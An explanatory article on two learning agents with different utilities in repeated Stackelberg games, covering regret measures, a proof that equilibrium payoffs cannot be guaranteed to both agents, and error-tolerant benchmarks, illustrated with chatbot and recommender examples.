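# When two learning agents with different goals can both do well

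## Two learners with different goals

A learning agent acts repeatedly and adjusts its choices based on the rewards they bring. Often it interacts with another agent that is also learning. For example, a shopper and an online store adapt to each other over months, as do two sellers whose pricing programs compete in the same market. Each agent has its own utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a value, and the two functions may give high values to different outcomes. Research on such pairs draws on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on online learning, a branch of computer science that studies decisions made before all the relevant data is available. The question here is when two agents that learn separately, without coordination, can each obtain high utility.

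Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, describe two everyday cases. In one, a person uses a chatbot over many exchanges. The person is the leader and moves first by choosing a prompt, or a general way of prompting. The chatbot is the follower and replies with a response or a style of response. The person learns which kinds of prompt work, while the chatbot uses the session history to tailor its replies to that user. Their goals can differ because the developer trained the chatbot towards social norms, such as avoiding violent language, that conflict with what the user wants. They can also differ by accident, when the chatbot optimises a measure that only partly captures what the user wants.

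Some evidence suggests that people do learn this way. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) examined people's prompts for the image generator Midjourney. As an interaction went on, users added more "magic words", which contribute no new content to the prompt, and their wording became more predictable to a language model. Users may have been picking up the phrasing that the generator handles best. The second finding is weaker because longer texts tend to be more predictable anyway, but the rise in magic words remained after correcting for length.

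In the other case, a recommender system leads by offering a slate of items, and the user follows by picking one. A user who returns to a film service many times is still discovering what they like, while the system learns about them from their picks. The goals diverge if the system pursues engagement at the expense of the user's welfare, or if a thumbs-up button is too crude to convey what the user thinks. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) models this interaction formally. The system offers two items per round, and the user chooses between them using her current estimate of her own preferences, so some of the choices the system learns from are mistakes. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the system sees only whether the user accepted an item, not how rewarding she found it. Learning in that model is harder than in the standard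 problem even though both parties are looking for the best recommendation for the user, and different goals would make it harder still.

### The repeated game

Donahue and colleagues put both cases into one model. The leader has a finite set of actions A and the follower a finite set B. When the leader plays a and the follower plays b, the leader's average reward is v₁(a, b) and the follower's is v₂(a, b). Both averages lie between 0 and 1, and neither agent knows them at the start. In each of T rounds, the leader chooses an action, the follower sees it and responds, and each agent receives its average reward for that pair of actions plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, as wide as the range of possible averages, so an agent must see a pair played many times before it can tell a good pair from a mediocre one.

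Neither agent sees the other's reward. Each is a bandit learner, named after the "multi-armed bandit" problem of a gambler facing several slot machines. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that such a learner observes only the payoff of the action it took. It has to use some rounds to explore uncertain actions and can use the rest to exploit the best one found so far. The leader has the harder problem because it has to learn both its own preferences and how the follower responds, and those responses change as the follower learns. An action that gave a low payoff in the first hundred rounds may give a high one later, once the follower has learned how to respond to it.

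In the weakly decentralised version of the model, the leader can see which action the follower took, while in the strongly decentralised version it sees only its own reward. The strongly decentralised version can apply to a chatbot even though the user reads its replies, because the relevant "action" may be something inside the system that the user could not interpret, such as its representation of what people prefer. Most of Donahue and colleagues' algorithms work in this harder version, and their negative results hold in both.

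This model assumes that the averages v₁ and v₂ stay fixed for all T rounds, so the user has stable tastes and only has to discover them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) instead models the case where recommending an item makes the user like that kind of item more in future. The system then partly creates the preferences it is learning about, and a fixed table of rewards no longer describes the game.

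### The equilibrium of a small game

If both agents knew everything from the start, the interaction would be a Stackelberg game, the standard model of a leader who commits to an action and a follower who responds to it. The table shows an example from Donahue and colleagues. Each cell lists the leader's average reward, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
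| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.6, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.15 |

If the leader plays a₁, the follower plays b₂ to get 0.1 rather than 0.05, which leaves the leader with 0.2. If the leader plays a₂, the follower plays b₁ to get 0.2 rather than 0.15, which gives the leader 0.5. A leader who foresees these responses plays a₂, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is (a₂, b₁), with 0.5 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. The leader would prefer the 0.6 in the top left cell but cannot get it, because the follower would answer a₁ with b₂.

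This reasoning requires the follower to know its own rewards and the leader to know how the follower will respond. As *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes, the leader usually needs to know the follower's utilities to predict that response. Two learners begin with none of this knowledge. After a₁, the follower gets only 0.05 more from b₂ than from b₁, which is hard to detect under so much noise, but its choice changes the leader's reward by 0.4.

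Definitions of the equilibrium differ on whether the leader can randomize. Hartline allows the leader to commit to a random mixture of actions, which helps the leader in this game. If the leader plays a₁ slightly less than half the time and the follower must respond before learning which action came up, b₁ is still the follower's better reply and the leader earns almost 0.55. Donahue and colleagues consider only unmixed actions. In their repeated game, the follower sees the leader's action before responding, so a follower who knows its own rewards would answer each a₁ with b₂, and the advantage of mixing would disappear.

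### Regret and other yardsticks

To judge a learner, one picks a benchmark, a target level of utility per round, and counts how far the learner falls short of it. For agent i with benchmark βᵢ,

Rᵢ(T) = βᵢ × T − (expected total reward of agent i over T rounds).

An agent's regret is how far its total payoff falls short of a benchmark. If the benchmark is the leader's equilibrium payoff of 0.5 per round, a leader that averages 0.4 has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. If it keeps losing 0.1 per round, its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, T. If regret were instead the square root of T, it would be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and it means the learner's average payoff approaches the benchmark in the long run.

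Research on learning in Stackelberg games has mostly measured only the leader's regret. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), for example, the follower always gives its best response, and the aim is to maximise the leader's reward. Donahue and colleagues instead measure the larger of the two agents' regrets, in the worst case over all possible reward tables, so a pair of algorithms passes only if neither agent suffers linear regret in any game. They count both agents because the human leads in one of their examples and follows in the other. They add that the software's utility can matter too, since a recommender that makes no money may go out of business, and a chatbot may sometimes serve social aims better than its user does.

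Two other kinds of regret compare an agent with its own past instead of an outside target. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) defines external regret as the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned if the other players had acted the same way. Swap regret measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing each action with another on the rounds when it played that action, with the replacement chosen separately for each action.

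A small example shows the difference between external regret and swap regret. An agent plays X for 50 rounds and earns 0.6 each time. The other agent then changes its behaviour, and the first plays Y for 50 rounds, again earning 0.6 each time, for a total of 60. If X pays nothing in the second half and Y pays nothing in the first, playing either throughout would have earned 30. A third action, Z, pays 0.9 per round in the first half and nothing in the second, so playing it throughout would have earned 45. No single action beats 60, so the agent has no external regret. But replacing X with Z would have added 0.3 in each of the first 50 rounds, which makes the swap regret 15. Low swap regret implies low external regret, but *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) notes that low swap regret is much harder to achieve.

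Neither quantity can replace regret against a benchmark, because both hold the other agent's behaviour fixed. Suppose the agents in the game above play the equilibrium (a₂, b₁) in every round. The leader has no regret against its equilibrium payoff, but its external regret is 0.1 per round, because a₁ would have earned 0.6 if the follower had kept playing b₁. A real follower would have switched to b₂, and the leader would have got 0.2.

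Welfare is the sum of the two agents' utilities. In the example, it is highest at the equilibrium, at 0.7. Adding utilities assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to both agents, which is doubtful when one utility belongs to a person and the other is a company's engagement score. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. This definition doesn't require comparing utilities between agents, but it is a weak test. Both the equilibrium and (a₁, b₁) are Pareto-efficient, even though (a₁, b₁) leaves the follower with 0.05, its worst result in the table.

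The maximin value is the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The leader can guarantee 0.4 by playing a₂, because it gets that much even if the follower replies with b₂. The follower moves second, so it can always pick its better reply. Its maximin value is 0.1, the better of its two payoffs when the leader plays a₁. The equilibrium gives each agent more than its maximin value. An agent that knew the rewards would have little reason to accept less than that value from any arrangement, though a learner may well get less for a while.

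### What "high utility for both" can mean

A "high" reward has to mean high relative to what the particular game offers each agent, because no algorithm could earn both agents more than a fixed amount, such as 0.5 per round, in every game. If the two rewards in every cell sum to 1, the agents' average rewards also sum to 1 however they play, so they cannot both exceed 0.5. In the example, the follower's equilibrium payoff of 0.2 is low on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is the follower's highest payoff anywhere in the table.

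How hard it is to set such a standard depends on how the two utilities are related. When they are identical, both agents want the same cell, so the obvious target for each is the best available reward. The agents still have to find that cell, and a follower's early mistakes can make a good leader action look bad, but neither agent has to give up reward for the other. When the utilities are exactly opposed (v₂ = 1 − v₁), the target is also clear. The follower's best response is always the leader's worst case, so the Stackelberg equilibrium gives each agent its maximin value, and neither can reasonably expect more.

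Most pairs of agents have goals that partly agree and partly conflict, which game theorists call a mixed-motive game. In the example, both agents prefer (a₂, b₁) to (a₂, b₂), but the leader prefers (a₁, b₁) to both, and the follower likes that cell least. The chatbot and the recommender are also mixed-motive cases. The user and the system both lose if the user gives up in frustration, but they can disagree about what makes a good reply or a good evening's viewing. In a less familiar case, one agent is almost indifferent between two outcomes that matter a great deal to the other. Their goals hardly conflict, but an error that barely matters to the first agent can do the second great harm.

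Two questions remain. The first is what target is reasonable for each agent when their utilities may be related in any way. Donahue and colleagues prove that no pair of algorithms can guarantee both agents their Stackelberg payoffs, the natural target, in every game, and they propose lower targets that allow for the other learner's errors. The second question is which pairs of learners reach a given target, how quickly, and how much each agent has to assume about how the other learns.

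## Why equilibrium payoffs cannot be guaranteed to both

Donahue and colleagues show that for any algorithms the agents use and any number of rounds T, there is a game with two actions per agent in which at least one agent's regret against its Stackelberg equilibrium payoff is proportional to T. The proof uses two games that look almost the same but have very different equilibria.

### Two games that look alike

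As before, each cell lists the leader's average reward and then the follower's. The games differ only in the follower's reward when the leader plays a₁ and the follower plays b₂, shown in bold.

| | Game 1: b₁ | Game 1: b₂ | Game 2: b₁ | Game 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, **0** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, **2δ** |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

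Here δ is a small positive number on the order of 1/√T, so it is smaller for longer interactions. In both games the follower responds to a₂ with b₁, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and the leader gets 0.5. The games differ in the follower's best response to a₁. In Game 1 it is b₁, which gives the follower δ rather than 0. The leader then gets 0.6 from a₁, so the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). In Game 2 the best response is b₂, which gives the follower 2δ rather than δ. The leader would then get only 0.2 from a₁, so it prefers a₂, and the equilibrium is (a₂, b₁).

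The leader's target, its equilibrium payoff, is therefore 0.6 in Game 1 and 0.5 in Game 2, while the follower's is δ in Game 1 and 0.6 in Game 2.

To find out which game they are in, the agents have to learn whether (a₁, b₂) gives the follower an average reward of 0 or 2δ. They can learn this only by playing that cell. Suppose T is 10,000 and δ is 1/(2√T), or 0.005, so the two possible averages are 0 and 0.01. Each observed reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Even if the agents played (a₁, b₂) in all 10,000 rounds, the average of the follower's observed rewards would have a standard error of 0.01, as large as the difference between the two possible averages. The best guess from that data would be wrong about 31% of the time. With a million rounds, the standard error falls to 0.001, but δ also falls to 0.0005, so the best guess would still be wrong about 31% of the time.

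### From confusion to linear regret

The proof turns on how often the agents play (a₁, b₁).

In Game 1, suppose the agents play (a₁, b₁) in at most half the rounds. No other cell gives the leader more than 0.5, so the leader loses at least 0.1 in each of the remaining rounds, or at least 0.05T in total. In Game 2, suppose they play (a₁, b₁) in more than half the rounds. The follower then gets only δ in those rounds instead of its target of 0.6, and loses about 0.3T. To avoid both losses, the agents must play (a₁, b₁) in more than half the rounds of Game 1 but at most half the rounds of Game 2. If a pair of algorithms did this reliably, we could use their play to tell reliably which game they were in, but the noise makes that impossible.

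Donahue and colleagues make this exact with a standard result from statistics, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which puts a floor under the errors of any test. Here it gives

P₁(at most half) + P₂(more than half) ≥ ½ exp(−2δ²T),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in Game 1 and Game 2 that the agents play (a₁, b₁) that often. The exponent measures how much evidence the agents can collect. Each play of (a₁, b₂) contributes 2δ² to it, and there are at most T plays. With δ = 1/(2√T) the exponent is −½ for every T, so the two probabilities add up to at least 0.30.

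The leader's regret in Game 1 and the follower's regret in Game 2 therefore sum to at least 0.05T × 0.30, or about 0.015T, so one of them must be at least half of that. Neither regret can be negative, because no cell gives the leader more than 0.6 in Game 1 or the follower more than 0.6 in Game 2, so a lucky run cannot cancel an unlucky one.

That bound is deliberately crude, and a direct calculation gives a better estimate of the loss. If δ is so small that the agents learn nothing about which game they are in, they must behave the same way in both. If they play (a₁, b₁) in a share p of the rounds and (a₂, b₁) in the rest, the leader loses 0.1(1 − p) per round in Game 1, and the follower loses about 0.6p per round in Game 2. Playing b₂ would only increase the losses. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/7. Each is then about 0.086 per round, which gives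 a regret of about 857 over 10,000 rounds.

### Why a central planner fails too

The result holds even when the agents are not isolated from each other. Donahue and colleagues prove the bound for a central planner, a single learner that chooses both actions in every round and sees both rewards. The planner can imitate any two separate algorithms by running both, giving each one only the observations its agent would have had, and playing the actions they choose. It can therefore do at least as well as two separate agents, so if it cannot avoid linear regret, they cannot either.

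The planner cannot avoid it, even with its extra information. The leader's rewards are the same in both games, so the planner cannot use them to tell which game it is in. It still has to estimate the follower's reward at (a₁, b₂) from equally noisy observations.

Although the planner cannot guarantee that both agents meet their targets, it can satisfy either one alone. It treats the four pairs of actions as four slot machines and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on one agent's rewards, ignoring the other's. If it uses the leader's rewards, it settles on (a₁, b₁) in both games and leaves the follower with almost nothing. If it uses the follower's rewards, it settles on (a₂, b₁) in both, and the leader falls 0.1 short of its target in Game 1.

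Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, had earlier found a similar obstacle for a central learner that can sample any pair of actions any number of times before recommending one action for the leader. For any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per agent in which, with probability at least 1/3, the recommendation is at least 0.5 worse than the best one. Losses during exploration don't count against this learner, so they cannot explain the result. The treatment of ties cannot explain it either. Bai and colleagues assume that an indifferent follower picks the reply that is worse for the leader, but they obtain similar results when it picks the better one.

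### Small to one agent, large to the other

The result comes from a more extreme form of the mismatch in the earlier example. After the leader plays a₁, the follower's two replies differ by only δ in the follower's reward but by 0.4 in the leader's. When T = 10,000 and δ = 0.005, the follower's choice affects the leader's reward 80 times as much as the follower's.

The value of a₁ to the leader therefore jumps from 0.6 to 0.2 when the follower's better response changes from b₁ to b₂, however small the margin. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes the leader's problem in two-player games of this kind as discontinuous for the same reason, and describes this as a serious complication for learning the equilibrium. When the value of a₁ drops, the leader's best choice changes to a₂, and the follower's equilibrium payoff rises from almost nothing to 0.6. So an undetectable change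 in one of the follower's rewards shifts the follower's own target by more than half the scale.

A small mistake by the follower can greatly reduce the leader's payoff only when two replies are nearly equal for the follower but very different for the leader. Bai and colleagues point out that this cannot happen when the agents' rewards always sum to zero, because if the follower loses 0.01 by mistake, the leader gains 0.01. It also cannot happen when their rewards are identical, because the leader then loses the same 0.01. For rewards between these two extremes, Donahue and colleagues show that both agents can approach their equilibrium payoffs if neither cares vastly more than the other about any difference between outcomes.

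The result also depends on noise in the rewards. If the agents saw average rewards exactly, they could tell which game they were in by playing (a₁, b₂) once.

### A new game for every horizon

The theorem concerns the worst case for each T, and the worst game changes with T. δ is 0.005 for 10,000 rounds and 0.0005 for a million. "Linear regret" here means that for every T there is a game in which one of the agents loses a fixed share of T, not that the agents keep losing at the same rate forever in a single game.

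Suppose the agents play the same game, built for 10,000 rounds, for much longer. Once the follower has tried each reply to a₁ a million times, its estimate of the difference in their average payoffs has a standard error of about 0.0014. The true difference is 0.005, so the follower can tell with some confidence which reply is better. The leader can then adjust, and the loss per round can shrink towards zero.

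Clear gaps in the follower's rewards therefore remove the obstacle. Bai and colleagues show that if the follower's best reply to every leader action beats its second-best by at least some fixed amount, a central learner with enough samples can find a leader action as close to the best as desired. For separate learners, *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) proves that suitably chosen algorithms converge to the equilibrium in fixed games with unique best replies. Donahue and colleagues note that earlier work reached the leader's equilibrium payoff in the limit of infinitely many rounds. They explain that they had to relax the target because they wanted guarantees that hold in every game for a fixed number of rounds T.

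How reassuring this is depends on the length of the interaction. If a user and a chatbot have 100 exchanges, the same formula gives a δ of 0.05, and the follower cannot reliably distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 0.1, which is not an unusual difference. The figure depends on the assumed noise, and with a standard deviation of 0.1, the differences the follower could not reliably detect would be ten times smaller. But in a short interaction with noisy feedback, such near-ties could be common, and a guarantee of eventual convergence would be of little use to the user.

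### Missing the target while doing well

Linear regret against the equilibrium is also a less informative measure of the agents' welfare than it seems. The next table compares three ways of playing when δ is close to zero. The average rewards are then nearly the same in both games, so one pair of columns covers both games.

| How the agents play | Leader's reward | Follower's reward | Leader's loss per round in Game 1 | Follower's loss per round in Game 2 |
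|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (a₁, b₁) | 0.6 | about 0 | 0 | about 0.6 |
| Always (a₂, b₁) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (a₁, b₁) in 1/7 of rounds, (a₂, b₁) otherwise | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

If the agents always play (a₂, b₁), the leader earns 0.5 and the follower earns 0.6 per round in either game. This is the equilibrium in Game 2. In Game 1, the leader's equilibrium payoff is 0.6, so it falls short by 0.1 every round and has linear regret. But the follower earns 0.6 instead of an equilibrium payoff close to zero, and the two rewards sum to 1.1 instead of about 0.6. Most people choosing an outcome for both agents would probably choose (a₂, b₁).

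The mixture with p = 1/7 has the smallest worst-case regret of the three, at 0.086 per round, but its total reward is 1.03, lower than 1.1. In these games, minimising the larger regret and maximising welfare require different behaviour.

This defence has limits. Always playing (a₁, b₁) also produces linear regret, and in Game 2 it leaves the follower with almost nothing when it could have had 0.6. Linear regret can mean a small loss for one agent and a near-total loss for another, so one has to look at the payoffs themselves. It is also unclear that self-interested learners would settle on (a₂, b₁) in Game 1. A leader that found the follower answering a₁ with b₁ would earn 0.6 by staying with a₁, and would have no selfish reason to return to a₂.

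### When the leader cannot tell its followers apart

A leader can also miss its equilibrium payoff against followers that never make a mistake. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, each round's follower is drawn at random from several types, each with its own payoffs. The leader commits to a random mixture of its actions, and the follower plays its best reply. The leader does not know the types' payoffs or how common each type is. After each round it sees the follower's action but not its type.

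In the hard games, the leader has to find a hidden target. The leader has three actions, so its possible mixtures form a triangle, which the proof divides into a very large number of small triangles. One of these is the target. If the leader's mixture lies inside it, all three follower types reply with an action that gives the leader a payoff of 1. Otherwise, they reply with one of three other actions, all of which give the leader 0. The payoffs ensure that the leader sees each of those three actions a third of the time for every mixture outside the target, so a failed attempt gives no hint about where to look next.

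The leader can do no better than try the corners where small triangles meet, and each attempt rules out at most six triangles. With 1,048,576 small triangles and a target placed at random, the leader has at least a 75% chance of earning nothing in its first 43,690 rounds. The number of triangles grows exponentially with the precision of the follower's payoffs. If each payoff takes L bits to write down, the number of rounds and the regret in the theorem are both on the order of 2²ᴸ. For 32-bit payoffs, that is about 2⁶⁴ rounds, far more than any leader could play.

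The horizon again depends on the game. In any one of these games, a leader with enough rounds to try every triangle would find the target, so the loss per round would eventually vanish, but the theorem shows that this can take impractically many rounds.

But here, unlike in Game 1 and Game 2, the missing information would solve the problem. If the leader also sees each follower's type after the round, the same work gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T when the number of leader actions is fixed. A single type's reply shows which side of the target the leader's mixture is on, so the leader can move toward the target. Knowing each type's payoffs in advance also helps. With that knowledge, the leader in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* has to learn only how common the types are, and it achieves regret of about √T from observed actions alone. Donahue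 and colleagues' central planner already sees every action and every reward, so this kind of disclosure would not help it.

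## Benchmarks that allow for the other learner's errors

Donahue and colleagues call their lower target a γ-tolerant benchmark, where γ is the largest error by the other agent that the target must allow for. Like the equilibrium payoffs, the benchmark is one number for each agent, and anyone who knows the table of average rewards can compute it.

### Building the two targets

The construction starts with the follower's errors. If the leader plays a, an ε-best response is a reply that earns the follower within ε of its best reply. The set of all such replies is

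Bε(a) = every b with v₂(a, b) ≥ (max over b′ of v₂(a, b′)) − ε.

When ε is small, the replies in this set look alike to a follower that is still learning, so it might play any of them. A cautious leader rates each of its actions by the worst reply in the set and picks the action with the best rating. That rating is

V(ε) = max over a of [ min over b in Bε(a) of v₁(a, b) ].

Game 1 of the previous section shows the effect, with δ = 0.005. After a₁, the reply b₁ gives the leader 0.6 and the follower 0.005, while b₂ gives them 0.2 and 0. At ε = 0 only b₁ is in the set, so a₁ is rated 0.6. At ε = 0.005 b₂ joins the set and the rating drops to 0.2. The action a₂ keeps its rating of 0.5, because the follower's payoffs from its two replies to a₂ differ by 0.2. V therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

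The follower needs a similar allowance for the leader's errors. Donahue and colleagues collect every leader action that might still be about as good as V(ε):

Aε = every a with (max over b in Bε(a) of v₁(a, b)) ≥ V(ε) − ε.

This test rates an action by the follower's most helpful near-best reply, because using the least helpful one could exclude the leader's true best action. In Game 1 at ε = 0.005, using the least helpful reply would give a₁ a rating of 0.2 and drop it from the set, although a₁ is the leader's equilibrium action.

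The two γ-tolerant targets are then

β₁ = min over ε from 0 to γ of [ V(ε) + ε ] for the leader, and

β₂ = min over ε from 0 to γ of [ (min over a in Aε of max over b of v₂(a, b)) + ε ] for the follower.

In the follower's formula, the leader picks the action in Aε that is worst for the follower, and the follower then plays its best reply.

The added ε is a penalty that keeps the target from falling too easily. Without it, the values inside the brackets could only fall as ε grows, because the sets Bε(a) and Aε grow with it, and the minimum would always come at ε = γ. With the penalty, and leaving ties aside, an agent's target drops below its equilibrium payoff only if allowing the other agent errors of some size ε lowers the first agent's payoff by more than ε. If the two utilities are exactly opposed, one agent's mistakes cannot hurt the other, so both targets stay at the equilibrium payoffs.

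Taking the minimum over ε also removes the need to fix the size of the errors in advance. To bound an agent's regret, Donahue and colleagues set ε to the size of the other agent's actual errors and compare the agent's earnings with the bracket at that ε.

These targets remove the conflict between Game 1 and Game 2. With δ = 0.005, the targets in Game 1 are 0.505 for the leader and 0.005 for the follower, and in Game 2 they are 0.5 and 0.015. A pair that cannot tell the games apart can always play (a₂, b₁), which earns the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6 and misses no target by more than 0.005. But if the pair always played (a₁, b₁) instead, the follower would earn 0.005 per round in Game 2, only 0.01 below its target, although its equilibrium payoff in that game is 0.6.

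### A follower that meets its target and does badly

In Game 2, the follower's loss is at least the leader's gain, since the leader prefers (a₁, b₁). Another game from Donahue and colleagues doesn't have this conflict. With δ = 0.01, its average rewards are as follows:

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.51, 0.40 | 0.20, 0 |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.50, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.02 |

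Both agents like (a₁, b₁) best, and it is also the equilibrium. Let γ be 0.1. For any ε below 0.01, the follower's only near-best reply to either action is b₁, and a₁ is the only action in the leader's set, so the brackets are 0.51 + ε and 0.40 + ε. Two things change at ε = 0.01:

- The reply b₂ to a₂ becomes near-best, because 0.02 is within 0.01 of 0.03. The cautious rating of a₂ falls to 0.40, but a₁ still has 0.51, so V stays at 0.51.
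- The action a₂ enters the leader's set, because its most helpful reply pays 0.50, which is within 0.01 of 0.51. The follower's best reply to a₂ earns only 0.03.

The leader's bracket is now 0.52, higher than before, so its target remains 0.51. The follower's bracket is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, which becomes its target. Larger values of ε up to 0.1 only increase the penalty. The next table compares these targets with the maximin values and a weaker version of the benchmark, which the next subsection defines.

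| Target | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium payoff | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| γ-tolerant | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Self-γ-tolerant | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Maximin value | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The follower's target is a tenth of its equilibrium payoff and only 0.01 above what it can guarantee itself. If the agents play (a₂, b₁) for a million rounds, each falls 0.01 per round short of its γ-tolerant target, so each has a regret of 10,000. That equals T^(2/3), the order of regret that the best algorithms guarantee against these targets in every game, so the pair does well by this standard. Yet the follower earns 0.03 per round when it could have earned 0.40, and the leader would also have earned more.

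The allowance is also larger than this game requires. If the follower has settled on b₁, a leader that tries each of its actions 180,000 times can estimate the difference between their payoffs with a standard error of about 0.0033, a third of the true difference of 0.01. It would usually find the better action well before the million rounds are over. Under this target, its only reward for doing so is the extra 0.01 per round in its own payoff.

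The leader's γ-tolerant target still can't be below its maximin value, because V(ε) takes the worst case over only some of the follower's replies, while the maximin value takes it over all of them. The same is true for the follower, whose target is computed over only some of the leader's actions.

### Forgiving an agent's own errors

Donahue and colleagues also define a weaker standard, the self-γ-tolerant benchmark, which forgives the agent's own near-misses as well as the other agent's. For agent i it is

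min over ε from 0 to γ of [ (min over a in Aε and b in Bε(a) of vᵢ(a, b)) + ε ].

Each agent now has to match only its worst payoff among the cells the two could reach by near-best choices. In the game above, at ε = 0.01, those cells are (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₁) and (a₂, b₂). The leader's worst payoff is 0.40 and the follower's is 0.02, so adding the penalty gives targets of 0.41 and 0.03. The leader's target has fallen by 0.1, which matches the figure in the paper's appendix, though the main text gives the difference as 0.4.

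The change is always small for the follower, because at any given ε the new formula replaces its best reply with one that is at most ε worse. The leader has no such guarantee, because an action is included in Aε based on the follower's most helpful reply, while the target is based on the least helpful one.

The self-tolerant target can be far below what an agent could secure by itself. In another of the paper's games, a₂ gives the leader 0.5 whatever the follower does. The action a₁ gives it 0.5 + δ after one reply and nothing after the other, and the follower's rewards for those replies differ by only δ. The self-tolerant target for the leader is δ. (The printed value is 0.2 + δ, but the cell in question gives the leader 0.) With δ = 0.01, a leader that earned nothing would miss its target by only 0.01 per round, although it could have secured its maximin value of 0.5 by always playing a₂.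 A target below an agent's maximin value is hard to defend as a standard of doing well.

With the weaker target, the leader can judge each action by the most promising of the follower's near-best replies, without waiting for the follower to settle down. This lets both agents learn faster and reach regret of about √T.

### Choosing the tolerance and the penalty

A larger γ can lower the targets but never raise them, because the minimum is taken over more values of ε. The small example game from the opening section shows how a tolerance can be too large. At its equilibrium, the leader gets 0.5 and the follower gets 0.2. For either leader action, the follower's payoffs from its two replies differ by 0.05. For any γ below 0.05, the γ-tolerant targets equal the equilibrium payoffs. At γ = 0.05, both replies to both actions count as near-best, so V falls to 0.4 and the leader's target is 0.45.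 The action a₁ also enters the leader's set, and because the follower can get only 0.1 there, the follower's target falls to 0.15. Donahue and colleagues report 0.5 and 0.15 for this case, but their definition gives 0.45 for the leader.

They use the example to argue that a large tolerance allows errors that learners could avoid. After the follower has tried each reply 7,200 times, a difference of 0.05 is three times the standard error. Over a long interaction, the follower should therefore find its better reply, and the leader should learn to expect it.

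A tolerance can also be too small for the guarantees to hold. Donahue and colleagues' main results for the γ-tolerant benchmark need γ to be large compared with

(|A| × |B| × log T / T)^(1/3),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions. This is roughly the size of the errors that the follower still makes once its main period of exploration is over. With two actions each, and ignoring constant factors, the expression is about 0.04 for a million rounds and 0.004 for a billion. In the game where both agents want (a₁, b₁), the follower's target returns to 0.40 as soon as γ is below 0.01. The theory therefore cannot promise anything close to 0.40 over a million rounds but might over a billion. A sensible γ shrinks as the interaction gets longer, and anyone who reports regret against this benchmark should state the γ behind it.

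The size of the penalty is a separate choice. Donahue and colleagues generalise it from ε to c × ε^d and study c ≥ 1 and d ≤ 1, which make it heavier. A heavier penalty describes an agent that is less willing to put up with the other's errors, and it raises the target. For the follower whose target was 0.04, with γ still at 0.1, the figures are:

| Penalty | Value at ε = 0.01 | Follower's target |
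|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10 × ε | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The higher target comes with a weaker guarantee. The regret bound grows as T^(2/(2+d)), which is T^(2/3) for the plain penalty, T^(4/5) for the square root, and nearly linear as d approaches zero. No setting of c and d is correct for every use. Under the plain penalty, an error of 0.01 by one agent excuses a loss of 0.01 by the other, which again compares utilities that may have no common scale. If the follower's rewards were in different units, the same mistake would have a different ε.

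### Targets that protect only the leader

Bai and colleagues had already used a similar benchmark for the leader, V(ε) at a single fixed ε, with no penalty and no minimum. Their central learner recommends a leader action worth at least V(ε) − ε, even if the follower makes errors of up to ε/2. This takes on the order of |A| × |B| / ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that in some games, a learner with substantially fewer samples must fall short of the equilibrium payoff by V(0) − V(ε) + ε.

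The two approaches differ more in how they judge the follower. Bai and colleagues require only that its reply be within ε of the best reply to whatever action the leader chooses. In the small example game, suppose the leader keeps playing a₁. The follower's best reply, b₂, earns it 0.1 and fully meets their requirement. But when γ is below 0.05, the follower falls 0.1 short of the γ-tolerant target every round. This shortfall is a real loss to the follower, although the leader caused it.

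In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let the leader commit to a random mixture of actions. In their robust equilibrium, the leader chooses the mixture that does best when the follower picks the reply worst for the leader, among replies whose payoff to the follower is less than ε below the best available. The leader's payoff lies between its maximin value and its ordinary equilibrium payoff, and never rises as ε grows.

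Mixing lets the leader give up a little of its payoff to make the follower's choice clearer. In the small example game, the mixture that earns the leader almost 0.55 leaves the follower nearly indifferent between its two replies. If the leader plays a₁ only 40% of the time, the follower expects 0.14 from b₁ and 0.13 from b₂. A follower whose errors are below 0.01 must then choose b₁, and the leader gets 0.54.

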